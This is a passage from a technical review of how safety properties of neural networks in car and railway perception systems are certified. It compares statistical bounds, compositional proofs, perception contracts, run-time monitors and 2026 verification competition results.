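| CamVid road scenes | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 65.9 million | 1024 × 2048 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes result uses the simplest version, without the clipping block, and only 921 calibration copies. The networks are roughly the size that a car might use, and they process whole camera frames. None of the proofs described so far covers such a task at this scale.

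On Cityscapes, the conformal method left less than 0.08 per cent of pixels uncertified, while SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify, which use smoothing, left between 5 and 39 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ. Smoothing covers every change within the radius but applies to the voting network, while the conformal certificate applies to the original network but covers only changes drawn uniformly at random from the same ball.

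The largest ball in that comparison has a radius of 0.82, and a Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a random change from the ball typically moves each one by less than a tenth of a grey level. Almost any network would keep nearly all its labels under such a change, so the low share of uncertified pixels is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker could instead concentrate the whole distance on a small part of the image. Hashemi and colleagues suggest replacing the method with robust conformal inference, which allows for less favourable distributions, but leave this to future work.

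### What a stated confidence adds to testing

Running a network on random inputs is a form of testing, as critics object, but the statistical bound turns the result into a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. Without the bound, an engineer who sees no failures in 100 samples might call a region safe, when the strongest claim those samples support at 99.9 per cent confidence is that at most 6.7 per cent of the region fails.

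Smoothing uses the same calculation but, unlike ordinary testing, gives a guarantee for every image within a radius. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the bound gives a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and the theorem turns this limit into the guarantee. This works because a vote over wide noise changes only gradually as the image changes. The last column of the table applies to σ = 0.5.

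| Samples, all successful | Failing share at most | Largest radius from smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 1.91 |

The other methods still bound only the share of images on which the network fails, and how useful this bound is depends on the chosen distribution. In the earlier example of a box of 2,700 pixel values, each of which may change by up to 10 levels, the images in which no value changes by more than 5 levels make up a share of about 10⁻⁸¹³. A network could fail on every one of them without affecting the bound, because practically every random sample contains some larger changes. Yet these are the images that most resemble what the camera recorded. Sampling at several radii would help, as would choosing a distribution that follows measured camera noise.

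The bound also becomes invalid if engineers retrain the network on the samples that failed and then test it on the same samples, so they have to draw new ones. The confidence applies to each certificate separately. Among certificates for 1,000 photographs with 99.9 per cent confidence each, at least one may well be false. To have 99.9 per cent confidence in all of them together, engineers need 20,000 samples per photograph instead of 10,000 for the same bound, which is a moderate increase.

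Even with these precautions, a sampling bound and a counterexample can both be correct for the same photograph. For most of the competition's sign photographs, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample within 3 levels. Ten thousand random samples from each of the same regions might well have included no failures, which would have supported a certificate that at most 0.07 per cent of the region fails.

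## The case for certifying one part and checking the rest at run time

Statistical methods certify a network before anyone knows which images it will process. A fourth group would leave part of the work until the car is driving and there is a particular image to check. They divide the perception stack so that the safety claim rests on a part small enough to verify formally. For the rest, they use run-time monitors, which run beside the network and reject inputs or outputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. Developers can then keep the large network as they want it, but the car needs a monitor that detects when the proof no longer applies and a safe response when that happens.

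### Proving only the last layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this idea to a network developed by Audi. A direct perception network like this one computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow straight from camera images, without first listing objects. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network's output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. As with the stop sign, no formula over pixel values describes such a bend, and these networks can have millions of neurons.

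Their method starts by cutting the network a few layers before its output. The values at the cut are called features. People label the training images according to whether the road bends to the right, and a small classifier learns to give the same answers from the features alone. It has to be correct on every training image. Cheng and colleagues then run all the training images through the front part of the network and record the range of the features. Finally, a verifier tries to prove that

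$$\text{no } n\in S \text{ satisfies both } h(n)=1 \text{ and } g(n)\in U$$

Here n is a list of feature values, S is the recorded range, h is the small classifier, g is the remaining layers and U is the set of forbidden outputs. Both h and g are small, so existing complete methods can handle them. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the features of each new image lie in S and raises a warning if they don't.

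Bound propagation from the pixels could give a range that holds for every possible image, so the proof would not need the monitor. But this range would also include the features of pure noise and textureless images. Cheng and colleagues found that the verifier then always produced counterexamples that experts dismissed because no camera would record them.

A separate minimum and maximum for each feature can still be too loose. Suppose two features a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the network steers 50(a − b) degrees to the right. These ranges allow anything from 50 degrees left to 50 degrees right. If a − b also stays between −0.1 and 0.6 on all the training images, the limits become 5 degrees left and 30 degrees right. Cheng and colleagues sometimes had to record such differences between neighbouring neurons to complete a proof.

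A successful proof covers every image whose features lie in the recorded range and which the small classifier recognises as a right-hand bend. This includes images nobody has taken yet, so the region is far more useful than a box of pixel changes around one photograph. The proof also holds no matter how the front part computes the features.

The weak point is the link between the features and the road. If the front part misreads a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the small classifier will probably output "no", and the network can then steer left without violating the proved property. The monitor may not warn either, because the features of a left-hand bend are well within the recorded range. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the small classifier is correct on all images, including those outside the training set. Without that assumption, they claim only a probability of 1 − γ,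 where γ is the chance that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. A small γ can be misleading. If 5 per cent of images show such a bend and the classifier misses 2 per cent of them, γ is only 0.1 per cent, but the proof does not cover one right-hand bend in fifty.

On these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far to the left, using images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. For some conditions they couldn't train a useful classifier. For example, the one for recognising traffic in adjacent lanes from the features did little better than chance. They think this is because a network discards information its output doesn't need, so little of it remains in the layers near the output.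 An earlier cut would preserve more information but leave more layers for the proof to cover.

Training can make the last layers more stable. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) uses interval bounds in the loss, as certified training does, but starts them at the features instead of the pixels. If this loss reaches zero, any image whose features all lie within a distance κ of a training image's features gets an output within a tolerance Δ of that image's label. The tolerance allows for imprecise labels, since two attempts to mark the lane centre in an image 1,280 pixels wide often differed by 10 pixels. The guarantee is useful only if images with similar features show similar roads, which still depends on the front part.

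### Chaining proofs across sub-networks

In the Audi example, a monitor checks that the front part keeps its features within a range. Compositional proof replaces this check with another proof. Engineers divide the network into sub-networks and prove that the first one always produces outputs in a range I when its inputs lie in the region A. They then prove that the second produces acceptable outputs G for every input in I:

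$$A\xrightarrow{\;N_1\;}I,\qquad I\xrightarrow{\;N_2\;}G\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad A\xrightarrow{\;N_2\circ N_1\;}G$$

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the range guaranteed by one part becomes the assumption for the next. Duong and colleagues use it in CoVeNN, a program that passes the sub-networks one at a time to an existing verifier and so needs much less graphics memory.

A proof done in parts loses precision wherever two parts join. Splitting the proof of the first two-neuron example after the ReLU step returns the lower bound at r = 1 to the interval method's −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. This happens because the second proof starts from a separate range for each neuron. More precise ranges wouldn't help, because both are already exact.

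With more joins, the losses can multiply. Suppose each sub-network only rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, and both numbers start between −1 and 1. After the first rotation, each number lies between −1.41 and 1.41. If the next proof allows every pair within those limits, it gives a range of −2 to 2 after the second rotation, but the true range is −1 to 1. After ten such steps, the proved range is 32 times too wide.

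CoVeNN therefore makes as few cuts as memory allows, preferably where few values pass from one part to the next. It also tightens the ranges. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the first proof limits two neurons to ±5 and ±10, while sampled outputs stay within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries ranges in between, ±3 and ±5, and runs the verifier to prove them. When this fails, it uses the verifier's bounds to decide how far to widen the ranges. The verifier proves the resulting ranges, ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough to finish the proof for the second part.

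They tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness properties of seven networks, with a limit of one hour per property and a 24 GB graphics card.

| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, ranges not tightened | 45 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |

The largest network has 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while neither verifier alone could prove any of them. This is an advance for deep networks, but that network has only 706,000 parameters, fewer than any of the three binarised sign classifiers. CoVeNN also can't refute a property, so it returned "unknown" for the other 45.

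### Proving the controller and limiting the perception error

The part to be proved can also be outside the perception network. A vehicle's controller works with a few numbers, such as its speed and its distance from the lane centre, and engineers have long had methods for proving properties of such systems. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes applying the assume-guarantee rule to the whole vehicle in this way. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes software that combines a neural network verifier's proof about the network with a proof about the rest of the system, built in a theorem prover (a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs).

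Even a small network behind the perception stage can be hard to verify. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied motion predictors for motorway driving with 84 inputs, including the car's own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests a high leftward speed when another vehicle is on the left. Computing the highest leftward speed the network could suggest in that situation took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network, which had four layers of 10 neurons, and 3.7 hours for one with 50 neurons per layer. With 60 neurons per layer, the computation ran out of time, though they could still prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017, but such a proof still assumes that the perception system has reported the other vehicle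 correctly.

A perception contract states how wrong the perception system may be before the controller becomes unsafe. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the idea. For each true state x of the vehicle, the contract M(x) is a set of permitted perception outputs. If R is a set of safe states, h(x, e) is the perception output in environment e, g is the controller and f gives the vehicle's next state, the contract has to meet two conditions:

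$$\text{conformance: } h(x,e)\in M(x),\qquad \text{correctness: } f(x,g(y))\in R \text{ for every } y\in M(x)$$

Both must hold for every x in R, and the first also for every environment the contract covers.

Suppose a car is d metres to the right of its lane centre, and at each step the controller moves it left by half the perceived offset y. Its new offset is d − y/2. To keep the car within 0.8 metres of the centre, y must be between 2d − 1.6 and 2d + 1.6. At the centre, the perception system can be wrong by up to 1.6 metres in either direction. At d = 0.8, any value from 0 to 3.2 is safe, so the system can place the car up to 2.4 metres too far to the right, but must not place it to the left of the centre. The contract can be much easier to satisfy than a demand for the same accuracy everywhere.

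Engineers can prove correctness without analysing the perception network. Conformance depends on the network, the camera and the weather together, and so far researchers have only tested it on data, though those tests can still be informative. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives contracts for landing an aircraft and for flying a drone through a series of gates. Its analysis gives the conditions under which each manoeuvre is safe and can also find dangerous conditions, such as a low sun.

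In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the weakest condition that perception must meet to keep a system safe. Their case study is based on an experimental Boeing system that uses a network called TaxiNet to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. They model the controller and aircraft as a finite-state system and first check that it is safe with perfect perception. They then work backwards from the unsafe states and rule out the position estimates that lead to them. In this model, a perception system keeps the aircraft safe exactly when it meets the resulting condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the condition for the network and camera, so they use it as a run-time monitor. If the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, it relies on the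 estimates alone and, to be safe, must reject some sequences of estimates that would have been harmless.

A contract can also help correct perception errors. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns to infer a bound on the perception error from the perceived value, and the controller can take that bound into account. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work back from the perceived value to the true states that could have produced it, and let the controller act on the riskiest. If the car ahead seems to be 30 metres away but could be anywhere between 24 and 33, the controller would assume 24.

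They tested this in simulation on an adaptive cruise control system that uses YOLO to find the vehicle ahead and another network to find the lane. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction prevented the violation in 33 (73 per cent) and increased the average completion time of those 33 by only 2.8 per cent. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the sets of possible states they had learned from data didn't always include the true state.

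### Certified control

A monitor could also observe the road independently and overrule the main system. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that this can work for cars. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and still prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions. A simple monitor that uses a laser scanner would either brake for snowflakes or miss some real obstacles. Distinguishing snowflakes from obstacles requires complex perception software, which nobody can verify.

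They propose that the main system should supply evidence for each action, which a small conventional program then checks. They call this evidence a certificate, but it supports one decision at one moment instead of covering a region of inputs. Checking the evidence may be easy even when finding it requires a large neural network. The certificate contains the proposed action and selected sensor readings. The sensor signs these readings digitally so that the main system can't alter them.

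In their example, the main system removes snowflakes from the laser data and submits the remaining points as a certificate that the road ahead is clear. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would leave a hole in the pattern or produce a point that is too close. If the main system wrongly removes a fallen branch along with the snow, the missing points leave a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

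The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the evidence has 2,162, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They also tried the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. These trials show that the design can work, but they don't give error rates. The proof doesn't cover thin obstacles, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

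### A monitor for railway signs

Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, tested how well the idea works on three signs used in German shunting yards. One means "stop" and the other two permit the train to pass. All three contain two semicircles and differ only in the semicircles' angle. A version of YOLO finds and names the signs, and its certificate consists of the image, the sign's name and the position of its bounding box.

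The monitor crops the image to the box, converts it to grey and uses a standard computer-vision library to find outlines. It looks for two outlines of suitable size that don't overlap, have nearly the same area and point in nearly the same direction. Their direction must be within 18 degrees of the angle expected for the named sign, which is 0 degrees for "stop", 45 for "track free" and 90 for the third sign. The three ranges don't overlap, so the monitor can't accept the same pair of outlines under two names. Each check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the network.

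Because suitable railway data are scarce, Roßbach and Leuschel pasted altered pictures of the signs onto video frames from train journeys. The alterations included noise, blur, scaling and changes in brightness. They tested three sizes of YOLO on the resulting 45,472 images, which contained 74,935 signs.

| YOLO parameters | Wrong detections | Wrong but accepted | Correct detections | Correct but rejected |
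|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 7,661 (18.9%) |
| 11.2 million | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 9,209 (18.8%) |
| 25.9 million | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 3,805 (9.1%) |

The monitor accepted only two of 30,619 wrong detections, but it also rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the correct ones. Because YOLO also missed or misread some signs, only about 44 to 53 per cent of all signs had a correct detection that the monitor accepted. Roßbach and Leuschel report a recall of 62 to 66 per cent, but their calculation doesn't count the rejected correct detections as missed signs.

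The monitor does nothing about a sign that YOLO fails to detect, and rejecting a correctly detected stop sign can be just as dangerous. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using a map of the track. If the train reaches a place where the map shows a sign but the system has found none, it can brake or act as if it had seen "stop". A car with an accurate map could do something similar, though temporary signs would be a problem.

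Their monitor also provides less certainty than the one for laser data. They haven't yet verified its code, and the proof they plan would assume that the library finds outlines correctly. Even a perfect implementation would confirm only that the box contains two suitable shapes, so a poster of the sign could pass the check. The method also benefits from signs with very simple geometry. A monitor for road signs would have to distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, which probably requires much more complicated rules.

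### False alarms and missed failures

Critics object that monitors reject good inputs and miss bad ones. The railway study supports the first objection more than the second, at least on generated images. The corrected cruise control had the opposite problem. It hardly delayed the car but failed in 27 per cent of the dangerous scenarios.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for TaxiNet with a run-time monitor. The network sorted the aircraft's heading error into three classes and was correct for 70 per cent of 11,108 images. The monitor, based on rules extracted from the network, accepted 9,125 images and rejected the other 17.9 per cent. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops or switches to a safe mode if too many in a row are rejected. Three rejections in a row would occur about 0.6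 per cent of the time if rejections were independent, but the true figure is probably higher because successive pictures show nearly the same scene in the same light.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the monitor for the Audi network raises a warning, but a simple calculation gives a rough limit. If training images and new images are independent draws from the same source, a new image falls outside the recorded range of any one feature with probability at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of training images. With 10,000 images and 100 features, up to 2 per cent of ordinary images could trigger a warning. Also recording the 99 differences between neighbouring features would raise this limit to 4 per cent. Engineers could widen the ranges to reduce false alarms, but then they would have to prove the property over a larger region.

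How much false alarms matter depends on what the vehicle can safely do next. A shunting locomotive can stop and wait for somebody to look at the sign, but a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway creates a new danger. Jackson and colleagues also warn against simply handing control to the driver, whose attention fades when there is little to do. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A car would therefore have to combine evidence from several images before reacting, which would delay its response to real failures.

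## Whether network size or region size sets the limit

In the 2026 competition, the number of inputs that may vary, and how far they may vary, predicts the outcome better than the parameter count does, although layer types and training also matter. The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, so the results are rough evidence against the common explanation that proofs about driving perception are scarce because the networks have too many parameters.

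### The 2026 results across networks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on twelve of the problem groups that Ladner and colleagues report. The third column gives the number of input values that can change within the region. A property is unsettled if the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample in time.

| Network | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
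| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
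| Collins Aerospace detector | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Binarised sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | unclear | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinese sign detector | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The parameter count for YOLOv2 is unclear because the competition's overview seems to contain a copying error. Its YOLOv2 row lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, nearly the same as the row for the database networks. But the benchmark has only one network, and its input is a 52 × 52 colour image with 8,112 values.

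α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the 265 properties in the four groups whose networks have more than 10 million parameters. It left the largest share of properties unsettled on the transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The overview's 25 groups show a clearer pattern when sorted by how many inputs can vary. In the 13 groups where at most 800 inputs can vary, α,β-CROWN left 2 of 2,007 properties unsettled. More than half of those properties come from one group of small sentence classifiers, but without that group it still left only 2 of 927 unsettled. In the other 12 groups, where thousands of inputs can vary, it left 184 of 1,351 unsettled and gave one wrong answer.

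PyRAT's results show the same thing more starkly. It proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties but none of the 68 true properties in the drone group, where the network has 275 parameters. The drone properties require a controller to keep a small drone stable throughout a band of states, a much larger region than slight changes to one photograph cover. They also had a much shorter time limit, about half a minute each.

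These results show only that a proof can succeed on a large network and fail on a small one. Network size still matters, because with the same kind of region, a larger network will usually have more undecided neurons and need more memory. Benchmarks may hide this effect, since the people who submit them also choose the regions and have little reason to combine a huge network with regions that no tool could handle.

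### What the VGG-16 proofs cover

Whether the 18 proofs for VGG-16 bring formal certification close to networks of the size used in cars depends on the regions they cover. Ladner and colleagues say that the regions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and that the pixels were chosen at random. Their report doesn't give the number of pixels for each property or how much the values may change.

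The size of a region depends on both how many values can change and how far each can change. If one pixel can take any colour, the region contains about 16.8 million different images with the usual 256 levels per colour. If all 150,528 values can change, but by less than one level, the region contains no other such image. A proof for the second region would therefore cover no new picture straight from a camera, although it would sound far more impressive.

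The running times offer some indirect evidence. α,β-CROWN needed between 9 and 26 seconds for each of the first 15 properties, but between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for each of the last three. All 18 properties concern the same network, so network size can't explain why the last three took at least 40 times as long. Presumably their regions allow many more pixels to change. If the six hours for this group were divided equally, each property had 1,200 seconds, so the slow proofs finished less than 150 seconds before the limit. Three other tools also proved the first 15 properties. Vibecheck proved one of the slow ones too, but only α,β-CROWN proved the other two.

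Verifying VGG-16 against a change to one pixel can be manageable because the change affects few neurons in the first layer. That layer has about 3.2 million neurons, made up of 64 filters applied at each of 224 × 224 positions. Each filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect only 9 × 64 = 576 of these neurons. The rest have fixed values and need no case analysis. The effect spreads in later layers. If every pixel can change, all 3.2 million first-layer neurons can change too.

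The last three layers of VGG-16 hold about 90 per cent of its parameters but only 8,192 of its 13.6 million ReLU neurons, so here too the parameter count is a poor guide to how much work certification takes.

Almost any ReLU network, whatever its size, has some region that is easy to certify around any image it classifies correctly. Unless a neuron's input is exactly zero, a small enough change to the image can't switch that neuron on or off. Because the number of neurons is finite, there is a radius within which none of them switch. Linear bounds are exact within that radius, and a still smaller radius keeps the correct class's score the highest. Rounding errors and exact ties in max pooling complicate this slightly. A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters therefore carries very little information unless it includes the region.

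### False properties and unsettled ones

α,β-CROWN and three other tools refuted all six properties of the Collins Aerospace detector, which has 1.2 million varying inputs. No verifier could prove these properties because they are false, so the lack of proofs doesn't show that the network is too large to verify. Ladner and colleagues published their report before receiving a description of this benchmark, so it doesn't explain what the properties require or how large the input changes are.

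α,β-CROWN also settled every property of the Chinese sign detector, and most of them were false. The problem there was the network, or an overly demanding specification, and a better proof method would not have helped. This benchmark has no published description in the report either, so its two varying inputs could stand for almost anything.

As the region around an image grows, a property is typically true and easy to prove at first, then true but hard to prove without a lot of case analysis, and finally false. The first two-neuron example went through all three stages. Better verifiers can help only in the second. A wider region can be easier to settle because the property may already be false there, which partly explains why the networks trained to be provable had fewer timeouts at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255.

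A refutation can be hard to interpret, as with the image generators. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as one network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance when all five inputs vary slightly. For example, if the requested distance is between 20 and 21 metres, the estimate might have to stay between 19.5 and 21.5 metres.

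When this check fails, the estimator may have misread the image, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. α,β-CROWN found such failures for 12 of the 21 properties and proved eight others. The published results don't show which of the eight networks those proofs cover, so they don't establish that anyone has proved a property of the largest network, which has 68 million parameters.

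The proportion of proofs in a group also depends on how its designers chose the images. For TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic linear method could already certify and kept only a small share with known counterexamples. For the transformers, they removed almost all images for which an attack succeeded. In the power-grid group, the designers adjusted the size of the changes until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample. So the 139 proofs out of 200 for TinyImageNet do not estimate its certified accuracy, and that figure is not directly comparable with the 123 out of 200 for the transformers.

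### What makes a proof difficult

Verification is easier when few inputs vary, because the verifier can split their ranges. Cutting the range of each of the image generator's five inputs into four parts gives 1,024 smaller regions, each with tighter bounds. Every pixel of the generated image may change, but only in ways those five inputs allow. Splitting the inputs also helps explain how α,β-CROWN could prove properties of the lattice networks over the whole square in which both inputs range from −2 to 2, even though some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters. The proofs took about 1 second for the first networks in the list and about 7.5 seconds for the last, which appear to be the largest. Many of these networks' weights are zero, which may also have helped.

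Thousands of varying inputs don't always make a proof difficult, though. In one benchmark, networks with up to 1.5 million parameters classify malware from about 4,000 inputs. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 120 of the 121 true properties there. Narrow input ranges can leave few neurons undecided, and some networks have margins so wide that loose bounds are enough. TinyImageNet has about three times as many varying inputs as CIFAR-100, but α,β-CROWN left fewer of its properties unsettled. The competition report doesn't state the radius for either, so the reason is unclear.

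Undecided neurons can make even a tiny network difficult to verify. The competition's logic puzzles have at most 100 variables and are encoded in networks with at most 35,000 parameters, but each variable can take any value from 0 to 1, so many neurons can be either on or off. α,β-CROWN proved all 50 true properties, PyRAT proved 39, and NNV and n2v proved none. In Relusplitter, which adds undecided neurons without changing what a network computes, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 problems, while PyRAT settled 94 and NNV 57. These differences show how much depends on the way a verifier handles the on and off cases. The Relusplitter results don't isolate the effect of the added neurons, though, because the problems also include the original networks.

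Layer types matter because splitting works better on some than on others. When a verifier splits a ReLU neuron at zero, each half is exactly a straight line. Attention layers, which compare different parts of an image, multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. If both values equal x, their product is the curve x². Between x = 0 and x = 1, a straight line joining the ends of the curve lies up to 0.25 above it. Halving the range reduces the largest gap to 0.0625, and each further halving divides it by four, but it never reaches zero. The verifier can still succeed if the margin is larger than the remaining error, but it may need many more cases than for a ReLU.

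The transformer benchmark therefore uses networks much shallower and narrower than usual. It also uses batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that changes with the image. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 properties unsettled. Curved functions aren't always such an obstacle. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 power-grid properties, which involve sines, cosines and products but have at most 402 varying inputs.

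α,β-CROWN typically needed about 2 seconds for each of its 66 proofs on the reduced YOLOv2, but it couldn't settle the other six cases within an average limit of 300 seconds. Training probably explains part of this good result. The network's designers trained it on deliberately altered images and added a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. They didn't include an ordinarily trained version of the same network, so these results don't show how much the training helped. The condition they chose is also lenient, because only one candidate box has to keep detecting the object.

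Memory is a separate limit because a verifier can run out of it before examining any case. nnenum's developers had reduced its memory use for convolutional layers and entered it for VGG-16, but it settled none of the properties. The competition ran it on a machine without a graphics card, and it is unclear from the competition report whether memory or time was the problem.

### An unconfirmed result for transformers

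The results in the transformer row depend heavily on the tool. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties, taking 0.8 to 1.5 seconds for each. If these proofs are correct, ACT solved 77 cases that α,β-CROWN could not.

Nobody has confirmed ACT's 200 claimed proofs, however. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. The benchmark contains few if any counterexamples that tools could find, because its designers excluded images on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The 200 claims may all be true, but the full score isn't evidence that ACT proved them, because a program that answered "proved" every time without analysing the network would have received the same score. In other groups, ACT received ten penalties for wrong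 answers or missing counterexamples, seven of them in a group with only eight false properties.

This concern arises in practice with SobolBox, which searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports a proof if none of those it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these results as unsound because the search can miss the true extremes. SobolBox still received full marks on the lattice networks and on a group about aircraft taxiing. For large networks, NNV can also use a conformal method, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. "Proved" in the competition's tables can therefore refer to different kinds of evidence.

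Even conventional tools sometimes give up certainty for speed. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claimed that its bounds allowed for rounding errors, and they ran it on a machine without a graphics card. In 2026 they used a machine with a graphics card, but made that claim only for calculations on the main processor. A possible solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

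### The distance to a vehicle's perception stack

The VGG-16 proofs cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The camera used for the German sign benchmark records about 28 times as many. A network that combines four successive frames from six such cameras would have about 100 million input values, more than 600 times as many as VGG-16. Car makers often reduce the resolution first, but that can erase a distant sign.

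Higher resolution also limits how many cases a verifier can process at once. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each of VGG-16's neurons takes about 108 megabytes per case at four bytes per number, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes could hold the bounds for about 220 cases. A full frame from the German camera would need about 3 gigabytes for the same convolutional layers, so only eight would fit. In practice the card would hold fewer cases, because verifiers also have to store weights, slopes and other intermediate results.

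Attention requires even more computation as images grow. One of the competition's transformers divides its image into 16 patches, which gives 256 pairs to compare. Dividing a street image of 1024 × 2048 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 8,192 patches and about 67 million pairs for each set of comparisons. Many practical networks compare only nearby patches or shrink the image first, but they still need far more comparisons than any transformer in the competition.

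Until 2026, the competition's standard specification language couldn't express properties that involved several networks or several uses of the same network. A specification for a video tracker may need such a property, because the tracker uses the same detector on successive frames. The new version of the language allows these properties, and the first problems written only in that version include two groups based on the ACAS Xu networks, which have just 13,000 parameters each.

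The steps between networks are also hard to verify. The database benchmark originally used a first network to choose which of several others should process the input. Its designers found this switch inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so they trained one larger network to do the whole job. A perception stack has a similar step when a detector selects which part of the image to pass to a sign classifier. Agate, another competition entrant, couldn't process operations whose output size depends on the input, such as cropping to a variable size. The YOLO properties avoid these difficulties because they concern the network's raw output, before any later program removes duplicate boxes or crops the image.

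## Whether certified regions can match and cover road conditions

A box of small pixel changes is a poor model of how camera images change on the road. If the camera moves so that a black bar on a white sign shifts one pixel to the right, pixels along the bar's edges jump from 255 to 0 or from 0 to 255. A pixel box needs a radius of 255 levels to include the new image, and a box that large includes every possible image. A sticker changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, while glare turns part of the image white. Fog changes every pixel, but in a regular pattern and often by far more than the 15 levels allowed in the competition's widest sign problems.

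A box wide enough to include such changes also includes unrelated images, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed with their brightened digit. Engineers therefore need regions defined by a few physical parameters, such as fog density or camera position, and a calculation that turns those parameters into images. The regions must contain the images a real camera would record, and together they must cover the operational design domain.

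### Light, fog and small movements in the image

Fog is surprisingly easy to describe for a flat sign. If t is the share of the sign's light that gets through and s is the light that the fog adds, a pixel x becomes

$$x' = t\,x + s$$

With t = 0.7 and s = 60, a dark pixel rises from 20 to 74 and a light one falls from 220 to 214. Because x is fixed for a given photograph, the formula is linear in t and s, and engineers can put it in front of the network as an extra layer, as Elboher and colleagues did for brightness. The region then has two free numbers, regardless of image size. But fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a full camera frame needs a distance for every pixel. One value of t is enough for a crop of a sign, because all points on the sign are at nearly the same distance.

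Kouvaros and Lomuscio also treat shifts and changes of scale as extra layers. When an image shifts sideways by a fraction t of a pixel, each new value is a blend of two neighbours, (1 − t)a + tb, which is again linear in t. The verifier needs a separate case for each whole pixel of movement. In a rotation, every pixel follows an arc, so the blend is no longer linear in the angle.

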